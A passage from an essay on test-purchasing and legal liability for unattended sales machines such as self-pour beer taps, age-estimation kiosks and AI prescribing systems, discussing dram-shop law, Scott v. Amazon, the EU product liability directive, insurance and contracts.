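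| False refusals by group | Refusals of entitled, sober testers, separately for each group | A gap between groups too large to be luck |
| Overrides | Withheld sales that staff released, as a share of all withheld sales, by employee | Any release with no named employee; a high rate calls for a review |
| Unanswered handoffs | Calls that timed out, as a share of all calls | More than one in 20 in a week, until there are enough staff |

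One hard-stop failure is enough reason to stop and investigate, because a fixed rule should never fail. If the tap has poured 40 ounces to one wristband, something is broken, probably at every site with the same software. An age estimate will sometimes be wrong. If the accepted error rate is 2%, five or more wrongful sales in 100 tests would happen by chance only about one time in 20, so five is a reasonable threshold for investigating.

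The same reasoning works for false refusals. If the machine refuses 5% of sober testers overall but 4 of the 20 with a limp, luck would produce a result that bad about one time in 60. The operator should then send those decisions to staff, because turning off the detector would let more drunk customers buy.

Regulators' targets for human sellers are too lenient to copy for machines, because a gap in a machine's checks, unlike a clerk's lapse, remains until someone fixes it, and teenagers who find it tell their friends. Vermont law sets a target of 90% compliance for tobacco sales, and the Vermont Department of Liquor and Lottery's *2025 DLL Tobacco Compliance Report* (2026) records 90.49% compliance across 679 tests. In Britain, shops that pay the testing company Serve Legal for audits passed 79% of their alcohol audits in the first part of 2025 (Convenience Store, 2025).

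The system must be quick to shut off. The off switch should work remotely, for one site or the whole network, and the person holding it should not need permission from whoever is responsible for sales. Where staff are present, they can take over the checks, as staff in the British shops did during the five-week pause. An unattended cabinet should lock.

Staff who answer handoffs need testing too, and regular feedback may help them. In a programme described by the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation (2018), young-looking adults visited shops and bars monthly and immediately told staff how they had done. ID checks rose from 80% of visits to 96%. The evidence is mixed, though, since one trial of a similar programme listed by CrimeSolutions found a significant effect and another did not.

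### What the tests will miss

No affordable number of test purchases can measure a rare harm. If one sale in 50,000 ends in a death, 1,000 tests will almost certainly turn up nothing. A test also ends when the machine sells or refuses, and the harm happens later, on the road or at home. A clean test record is therefore a poor reason to sell a product unattended if a single ordinary purchase can kill.

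Test results also go out of date when the supplier updates the software, a lens gets dirty, low winter sun reaches the camera, or a university term brings in a thousand 18-year-olds. Twenty test purchases a month would have an 88% chance of catching at least one failure if the wrongful-sale rate rose to 10%, but could easily miss a rise from 2% to 4%. The operator can get a cheaper early warning by tracking the share of customers the machine asks for ID each week. If that share drops from 40% to 25% with no change in the clientele, the software has probably changed. The operator should repeat the bench tests after every update.

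Buyers learn, which is the hardest thing to allow for in a test. Van Hoof's second group of Dutch testers heard what the first had discovered, and bought 53.92 litres of alcohol on its first day, almost exactly what the first group had bought on its last (53.93 litres). The researchers had also paid the testers a bonus for every litre, according to DutchNews.nl (2015). Most test programmes send testers who try once and leave, which measures how well the machine refuses an inexperienced buyer. An operator who wants to know how the machine will perform after six months near a school should pay testers for each success, let them compare notes, and plan for the success rate they reach on the last day.

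## Who is liable when the machine gets it wrong

Suppose a bar in Pittsburgh has a wall of self-pour taps. At seven on a Friday evening, an employee checks a sober man's ID, gives him a wristband and goes back to the dining room. By half past nine, the man has poured 24 ounces of strong beer and drunk whisky from a friend's flask. He staggers up to the wall, misses the wristband reader twice and pours another eight ounces. No employee is nearby, but a camera above the taps records him. Ten minutes later he drives into a cyclist and leaves her with a serious brain injury.

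Her lawyer could sue the driver, the bar that holds the licence, the building's owner, and the companies that supplied the tap and its software. If the machine had released a medicine, the lawyer might also sue a pharmacist or doctor.

### The licensee

*Raising the Bar* (Fabiano, 2024) explains that two sections of Pennsylvania's liquor code would govern the claim against the bar. Section 4-493 forbids a licensee to sell alcohol to a visibly intoxicated person, or to permit such a sale. A licensee who breaks this rule is negligent *per se*, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness separately. Section 4-497 protects the licensee from claims by strangers hurt off the premises by a customer, unless the customer was visibly intoxicated when he got the drink from "the said licensee or his agent, servant or employe".

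The cyclist therefore has to show that the bar sold the man the last beer, that he was visibly intoxicated at that moment, and that the sale was a legal cause of the crash. The bar could dispute all three. It might argue that the man served himself, and that a tap is not an agent, servant or employee. This argument is weak, because the section also covers sales by the licensee itself, and the bar owned the beer and took the money. The bar has a stronger argument if the man bought a prepaid allowance at seven, because it could argue that the sale took place then, when he was sober.

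New Hampshire's legislature has mostly ruled out these arguments by treating each sale as one between licensee and patron and by barring intoxicated patrons from the taps. A bar there still has a duty when a customer who was sober at seven comes back drunk at half past nine.

### If no employee saw the customer

The hardest question in the Pennsylvania case is whether a man can be "visibly" intoxicated when nobody is looking at him.

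The bar would argue that he cannot. Legislators wrote the rule for a bartender facing a customer, to punish a seller who notices signs of drunkenness and pours anyway. In *Detwiler v. Brumbaugh* (1995), the state's Superior Court called section 4-497 "clearly a limiting provision" that shields licensees. Holding the bar liable for drunkenness that no human perceived would come close to strict liability, which the legislature did not choose. The courts have also said that a drinker suing for his own injuries must first prove that an employee or agent served him, and no employee served this man.

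The cyclist would reply that the words describe the customer and do not mention what the seller knew. A staggering man is visibly intoxicated even if the bartender has her back turned, and a bar could not escape the law by telling its staff not to look at customers. In *Fandozzi v. Kelly Hotel* (1998), the Superior Court accepted that circumstantial evidence can prove visible intoxication, so a plaintiff does not always need a witness who saw the drink being served. She would add that the bar chose to leave the taps unattended, and that its own camera recorded the signs of intoxication. A company that keeps a recording for its own purposes should not be able to disclaim what it shows.

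The cyclist's reading fits the words of the statute better and avoids rewarding bars for removing their staff. But the courts developed their tests in cases about human servers, so the bar's argument might still succeed. The table assumes that the drink contributed to the crash and shows how much depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | He staggers; camera records it, nobody watches | He staggers; no camera | He is drunk but shows no signs |
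|---|---|---|---|
| Any sale that contributed to the intoxication (roughly Illinois) | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Visible signs, on the cyclist's reading | Liable | Liable if other evidence proves the signs | Not liable |
| Visible signs, on the bar's reading | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knew or should have known | Liable if a reasonable seller would have watched | The same, if she can prove the signs | Liable only if something else, such as the amount poured, should have warned the bar |
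| Actual knowledge only | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

In 2023, Alabama moved from near the first row towards the fourth. A claim under the state's current law depends on whether the customer was visibly intoxicated and on what the provider knew or reasonably should have known when it served them, according to WSHB's *The Evidence at the Point of Service Takes Center Stage*.

If operators are liable only when they actually knew a sale was unsafe, they have a perverse incentive to monitor customers as little as possible, because a camera or breath sensor can only produce evidence against them. A "should have known" test removes much of that incentive. It also makes recordings useful to a careful operator, since footage of a man walking steadily to the tap may be its best defence.

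### The decision to leave the taps unwatched

The bar's real mistake was a manager's decision, days or months earlier, to leave the taps unattended. Pennsylvania's statute does not directly address that decision, so lawyers often add an ordinary negligence claim, alleging poor policies, poor training or a failure to stop a drunk customer from driving. Bars routinely answer that section 4-497 rules out such claims.

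The state's trial courts disagree. In 2008 a Dauphin County court accepted the bars' argument. In 2019 a Lawrence County court let a negligence claim proceed alongside the statutory one, calling the two complementary. Fabiano found that no appellate court had settled the matter. He argues for allowing both claims and compares a bar to a hospital, which can be negligent as an institution apart from its doctors' errors. The comparison suits a tap wall particularly well, because the institution made every decision and no individual server was at fault.

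It doesn't remove the words "No licensee shall be liable", though. If the man had looked sober, the section would probably defeat the cyclist's claim however bad the bar's policies were. Under a compromise, she would first have to prove visible intoxication, and could then also rely on the lack of staff to help the jury understand why the sale happened.

### Defences written for human sellers

A seller who checks ID carefully and is deceived by a good forgery often has a defence, but its scope varies. On 6 November 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a $900,000 verdict against Walmart over a self-checkout sale. Blevins (2026) reports in *Alabama Supreme Court upholds $900,000 verdict against Walmart* that a 20-year-old student used a fake Georgia driving licence in March 2022 to buy champagne and a 12-pack of hard seltzer. An employee looked at the licence for less than five seconds and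 approved the sale. The next day the student drank at least four of the seltzers, drove, and killed James Reed, an 80-year-old man crossing the road on a mobility scooter.

Walmart argued that the ID check protected it. The majority replied that Alabama's regulations require a valid licence as proof of age, and that the trial judge was right to let the jury decide whether the sale was unlawful. An expert had testified that the edge around the photograph and the position of the signature showed that the licence was fake. Justice Will Sellers dissented because he thought Walmart had taken reasonable steps. The sale came before the 2023 amendment, so the older, stricter law applied. Under the amended law, Walmart could have argued that a reasonable seller would not have spotted the forgery, but the inspection lasted only five seconds, which might have weakened that argument.

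A scanner might have caught the fake, and its log would show what it had checked. If a better forgery had passed the scan, the log would be useful evidence of reasonable care under the new law. Under the old law, the operator could still have lost, because a forged licence is invalid even if it passes a scan.

Other defences are more explicitly written for a human seller. Florida gives a licensee a complete defence to a civil claim over an underage sale if the buyer falsely showed that he was old enough, the licensee carefully checked his ID, and his appearance would have convinced an ordinarily prudent person. An unattended machine can check the ID, but without a camera it cannot assess the buyer's appearance. An operator with age-estimation software could argue that the software's estimate meets the appearance condition, and would want the machine to log it.

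In Texas, an employer is not responsible for an employee's unlawful sale if the employer requires approved training, the employee took that training, and the employer did not encourage the violation. When a machine makes the sale, there may be no trained employee, so the defence may not apply. A Texas operator should be able to identify who issued each wristband, keep that person's training certificate, and not assume that the defence covers what customers pour from the tap afterwards.

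### Scott v. Amazon

An online store never sees its buyers, so every sale has the same problem as an unwatched tap. The store may still know a great deal about what buyers do with a product. The most important recent ruling on the legal consequences of such knowledge is *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided on 19 February 2026.

Four people aged 17 to 27 bought a toxic chemical on Amazon's website in 2020 and 2021 and died by suicide. Their families sued Amazon, which asked the courts to dismiss the claims before trial. Judges must assume at that stage that the families' allegations are true, but no court has yet found that the alleged events happened.

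The families say that bereaved parents warned Amazon's customer service about such deaths as early as 2018. Later warnings included a letter from members of Congress and a March 2021 letter in which the Food and Drug Administration said that people had used the product for suicide. One supplier withdrew its version immediately. Two other online marketplaces had already stopped selling the chemical. Amazon complied with restrictions in other countries but kept selling the product to Americans without checking their age. The families also allege that Amazon deleted reviews in which relatives of the dead tried to warn other customers.

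They accuse Amazon of more than failing to refuse sales. Its recommendation software allegedly steered people who looked at the chemical towards other products that would help them die by suicide, and Amazon sent reminder emails to people who had viewed it. The warnings are relevant to what the company knew, and the recommendations to whether it made the danger worse.

The trial court let the case go ahead, but in 2024 the state's Court of Appeals dismissed it. The appeals court accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care but held that a suicide is a superseding cause, meaning that it breaks the chain of causation between a seller's carelessness and the death. It relied on a 1930 case about a man who took his own life after a taxi had injured him. His widow lost because she could not show that the injuries had left him unable to control or understand what he was doing.

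All the Supreme Court justices agreed that the appeals court was wrong. The majority held that a product seller must use reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of its sales, and that this duty applied to Amazon. It also held that suicide is not, as a matter of law, a superseding cause that blocks these claims. It distinguished the 1930 case instead of overruling it, pointing to a 1971 decision about a hospital that already knew a patient was at risk. Because the hospital had a duty to guard against that risk, it could not automatically be excused when the harm occurred. The families say that Amazon also knew of the risk before it sold the chemical.

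Three justices wrote separately. Steven González thought a jury could find the alleged recommendations reckless or intentional, and saw no difference between software that groups products on a screen and a shopkeeper who puts them on one shelf. Salvador Mungia would have overruled the old suicide rule, partly because it dates from a time when a victim slightly at fault recovered nothing, whereas Washington now reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault. Sheryl Gordon McCloud agreed with most of that but wanted juries to decide the effect of each suicide, without a blanket rule in either direction.

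Mungia's opinion also bears on unattended taps. In 1982 the same court had held that a gun shop could be liable for handing a gun and ammunition to a visibly drunk man, who left and shot someone. Mungia argued that an online seller can owe the same duty if it knows or should know that the buyer is vulnerable, even if it does not observe him directly. The opinion is a concurrence, so it does not bind other courts, but it is the best available answer to an operator who argues that its machine cannot see the buyer.

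The case has returned to the trial court in King County, where the families must still prove to a jury that suicide was a foreseeable result of selling the chemical, that Amazon failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths. Amazon can still raise defences, including misuse of the product. By the time of the ruling, families had filed at least 10 lawsuits over 28 deaths, according to Halverson (2026) in the Seattle Times.

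### The argument over the ruling

Amazon warned that the families' theory would expose a retailer to claims after hearing of a single misuse, and would let juries ban well-made products. The court answered that it had decided only whether the complaint was sufficient. That is correct, but retailers still don't know how many warnings are enough to make them liable, and some will settle cases they might have won.

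Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is*, by defence-side lawyers, goes further and argues that only banning the sale of a chemical with legitimate uses could have stopped "these determined decedents". But the families allege that all four sought help or otherwise tried to undo what they had done, and Mungia cites research that many people who survive the first moments of an attempt find that they do not want to die. Sales could also have been restricted without a ban. In 2022 Amazon limited sales of the dangerous form to business customers, and in 2025 Washington's legislature restricted it to verified commercial buyers. Amazon has since stopped selling that form altogether.

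Courts have also disagreed over whether the product must be defective. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), a federal court read Washington's statute to require a defective product, while the state appeals court did not. The Supreme Court analysed the claim as ordinary negligence, which consists of duty, breach, harm and causation, without adding a defect requirement. An operator can therefore be liable for selling a product with no defect to the wrong person.

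Courts in other states have sided with the companies. Fisher (2026) reported for Legal Newsline on 3 December that the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled that a company could not be sued over the deaths of people who used the same chemical. In May 2026, a Georgia seller of kratom, a herb with drug-like effects, won a lawsuit brought by the family of a 27-year-old man over his death. Barnes & Thornburg, which represented the seller, says the appeal court regarded its client as a product seller, not a manufacturer. A retailer that ships nationally cannot rely on the most favourable of these rulings.

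The Washington court ruled that warnings about a product were enough to get the case to a jury, even without knowledge of any particular buyer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued in its brief that Amazon's customer data gives it greater insight into how people are likely to use what they buy. That is plausible, but a duty to search purchase histories for signs of despair would mean intensive surveillance and many false alarms. It would be simpler to stop open sales of a product once the warnings are serious, and to show people who search for it a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States.

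### The owner of the site

The building's owner may be a different company from the licensee, particularly when an outside firm runs a cabinet in a hotel, an office or a block of flats. Owning the building does not normally make a company the seller. The owner's position changes if it takes on part of the seller's job, for example by having its security guards watch the camera or its receptionist hand out wristbands. If the guard on duty saw the man stagger and did nothing, the cyclist could argue that the owner had promised to watch and had done so carelessly.

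A vague monitoring arrangement is the most dangerous, because each side may think the other is watching. In a scheme like La Galere's, with shops in apartment buildings, the contract should state who monitors the video and when, and who can shut the machine off. The guard watching the video should have that power, because monitoring gives little protection without it.

### The manufacturer and the software supplier

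The cyclist has a weak claim against the tap's maker if the tap worked as intended. It stayed within its 32-ounce limit, and the law did not require it to detect drunkenness. Her case would be stronger if a fault had let him pour 50 ounces, if the software had failed to carry out a bartender's command to switch off his band, or if the maker had advertised an intoxication detector that did not work. She would still have to show that the fault made a difference.

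In American law, strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, because the usual definition covers tangible goods, but the trend is towards including it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, let a product claim proceed over defects in a chatbot app. A meter or valve inside a tap is plainly a product, but it is much more doubtful whether age-estimation software that an operator rents over the internet is one.

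In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 makes the manufacturer liable for death, injury and certain other losses that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Any injured person can claim, including someone who never used the machine. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, except free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Older machines stay under the 1985 rules.

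Suppose the same crash happened in Ghent with a new tap, after an update the previous week had disabled the cut-off and let the driver pour twice his allowance. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left their hands. The directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Under the directive, the driver's own wrong also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist.

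Software defects are hard for an outsider to prove. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim presents a plausible claim. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it would struggle to do so without logs and version records.

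The directive does not make a bar liable merely for operating a defective machine, and it doesn't help a victim when the machine worked correctly but the bar should have had staff present. Each country's own law governs those claims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but dropped it in 2025.

### The pharmacist or physician

When a kiosk releases a harmful medicine, the pharmacist who approved it is an obvious defendant, even if they were working remotely from another city. The usual test is whether a reasonably competent pharmacist would have caught the problem. Clarithromycin and simvastatin should not be taken together, so a pharmacist who approved clarithromycin for a patient with simvastatin on her profile would have trouble defending that, whatever the software displayed. If the simvastatin was missing from the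 profile, attention would turn to whoever designed a process that didn't include asking patients what else they take.

The pharmacist's employer may owe far more. The Washington State Attorney General's Office announced that a judge had ordered the supermarket group Albertsons to pay $900 million for failing to guard against opioid misuse. The order concerned a pattern of failures across many pharmacies, and a central kiosk system could quickly repeat that kind of failure.

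Under the long-standing learned intermediary doctrine, American drug makers generally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and passes on what matters. If an AI renews a prescription and no doctor reads the case, it is unclear who the intermediary is. A patient could argue that the drug maker should have warned her directly, or that the AI company took on the doctor's duty along with the task. During the phase of Utah's pilot in which doctors approve every renewal, the doctor can still be held responsible for the decision. Once doctors check only a sample, most patients will have no doctor to sue, and the AI company should expect to be sued instead.

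### The buyer

The driver is most at fault in the Pittsburgh crash, and the cyclist's first claim is against him. He may have very little money, and Pennsylvania requires drivers to carry only $15,000 of insurance for one person's injuries. If a jury set her damages at $2 million and put 80% of the fault on him and 20% on the bar, the division would matter a great deal because he might be unable to pay his $1.6 million share.

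Since 2011 Pennsylvania has normally made each defendant pay only its own share, which would leave the bar owing $400,000, but the legislature made an exception for licensees who violate section 4-497. The cyclist could therefore collect the whole $2 million from the bar, which would have to try to recover the driver's share from him. Because a bar that was only slightly to blame may have to pay the full amount, the dispute over "visibly" is worth fighting.

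The man could also sue the bar for his own injuries, since Pennsylvania allows claims by overserved customers. That claim would be much harder to win because the state reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault and bars the claim if his share exceeds the defendants', which it very likely would here.

A buyer who gets past the machine's checks with a borrowed wristband or fake licence also bears part of the blame. The deception helps the operator most where liability depends on what a reasonable seller should have known, and least if the operator already knew that customers were swapping wristbands and had done nothing.

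### Whether liability prevents crashes

Dram-shop liability would be worth having for compensation alone, but its defenders say it also makes bars more careful. Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues (2011) reviewed eleven studies for the Community Guide, a series of reviews that supports American public-health policy. Most of the studies compared deaths in states with and without such liability, or before and after a state adopted it. Liability was associated with a median fall of 6.4% in deaths from alcohol-related crashes, with results between 3.7% and 11.3%. In a state with 300 such deaths a year, that would mean about 19 fewer.

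All the estimates point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but states that adopt dram-shop laws may also be tightening their drink-driving laws and policing. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

A Texas study offers stronger evidence of cause because the change was sudden. Wagenaar and Holder (1991) examined single-vehicle injury crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, around two major lawsuits against alcohol sellers filed in 1983 and 1984. They also compared the trend with other states. Such crashes fell by 6.5% after the first suit and by a further 5.3% after the second. Publicity about the suits may have changed drivers' behaviour as well as bartenders', and one state in the 1980s is a weak basis for predicting effects in another today.

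More recently, Scherer, Fell and colleagues (2015) found a smaller effect in a narrower group. In their analysis of fatal crashes from 1982 to 2012, dram-shop liability was associated with a 2.4% reduction in their measure of fatal crashes involving underage drinking drivers. Young drivers often get alcohol from friends or at home, where a bar's fear of lawsuits has no influence. According to federal figures that Fabiano cites, about half of drunk drivers start drinking at a bar, so many crashes would still happen even if every bar complied perfectly.

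These studies concern human servers and the managers who train them. With a machine, liability can work only through the people who choose its settings and staffing. They may respond more consistently than bartenders do, because one cut-off setting applies at every tap. But if courts accept that nobody knew the customer was drunk because nobody was there, automation would remove the legal pressure that seems to have produced the benefit in these studies.

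### Insurance and contracts

The bar can insure against the cyclist's claim, but in the United States it will generally need separate liquor liability cover, because ordinary business policies usually exclude alcohol claims against companies that sell alcohol. An operator should get the insurer to confirm in writing that this cover includes sales with no employee present. Many policies were drafted for staffed bars, and an insurer that learns of the tap wall only after a crash has a reason to look for grounds to deny the claim.

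Pharmacies also risk buying the wrong insurance policy. Rabb (2026), in *Alabama Pharmacy, Not Agent, at Fault for Not Reading Policy*, reports on a pharmacy that faced a $5 million judgment and then a dispute over its missing professional liability cover. The insurance agent was cleared after years of litigation.

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use in general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A bar whose robot bartender uses a language model to take orders should therefore check its policy for this exclusion as well as the one for alcohol.

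Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy for its AI prescribing system that holds the system to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. The policy gives injured patients an insurer who can pay, which matters because the company is young. But the policy may be too small. Doctors' policies commonly pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, on the assumption that one doctor rarely harms many patients in the same way. If one faulty rule harmed 200 patients, claims of $100,000 each would total $20 million. A state approving such a system should ask what the annual limit is and whether the insurer would treat 200 patients harmed by one error as 200 claims or as one.

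Contracts can shift the loss between companies, but they do not bind the cyclist, who did not sign them. A bar may get its tap supplier to indemnify it, meaning the supplier will reimburse it for certain claims. Software contracts often cap that reimbursement at a year's fees, which for a bar paying $12,000 a year would cover less than 1% of a $2 million judgment. Suppliers may also reasonably want the bar to indemnify them, because they cannot see who is at the tap.

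A sensible contract makes each company bear the losses from what it controls. The supplier should bear the loss when the meter, the cut-off or an update fails, and the bar should bear it when its staff were absent or ignored an alert. The contract should also prevent the supplier from deleting logs once either side reports an accident, because they are evidence of which failure occurred. Under the new European Union directive, a contract cannot limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but companies can still agree among themselves who bears the final cost. The directive expressly lets a manufacturer waive its claim against a small software firm that supplied a component.

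### Strict liability or negligence

The case for strict liability is that the operator has almost all the information. The cyclist cannot know what the camera recorded, how the supplier set the software or how many warnings the manager ignored. Under strict liability, she would not need to find out. The operator would also have to treat every injury as a business cost, including those that reasonable care would not have prevented. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care at each machine has no financial reason to consider the injuries that installing 500 more might cause.

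Alabama's experience suggests how expensive liability can be for sellers. The Alabama Retail Association blamed the state's old law for an insurance crisis. By April 2023 only three insurers offered liquor liability cover, and the required $100,000 of cover could cost as much as $35,000 a year. An insurance-industry body had given Alabama the worst grade for liquor risk, 10, against 3 or 4 for its neighbours. The association represents sellers and had an interest in the reform, and $35,000 was the highest price, not the average. Even so, a small bar charged that much would pay about a third of the sum insured every year, for cover far below the $900,000 that the jury awarded against Walmart.

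Strict liability would also push operators to refuse more people. If the bar must pay whether or not the customer showed any sign of drunkenness, its cheapest protection is a very strict detector, and the people it wrongly refuses, including many with disabilities, have no comparable claim against the bar. Studies of dram-shop laws do not resolve this, since they mostly compare having liability with not having it, rather than one kind of liability with another.

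The two liability rules suit different failures. Strict operator liability is reasonable when a machine breaks a fixed rule, for example by selling after hours, pouring past the legal limit, or releasing a drug that no pharmacist approved. The operator can prevent nearly all of these failures by testing, without judging anyone's appearance, and can seek reimbursement from the supplier.

For sales to drunk customers, negligence is the better rule if the operator has to produce the evidence. If the operator cannot supply the footage and pour log for a sale, a court could presume that the customer was visibly intoxicated and that the operator should have known. The Pittsburgh bar would lose under that rule, because its video shows the man staggering at a tap it had left unattended. A bar whose video showed him walking straight and whose attendant had spoken to him ten minutes earlier would have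 a good defence, and the cyclist would have to seek compensation from the driver.
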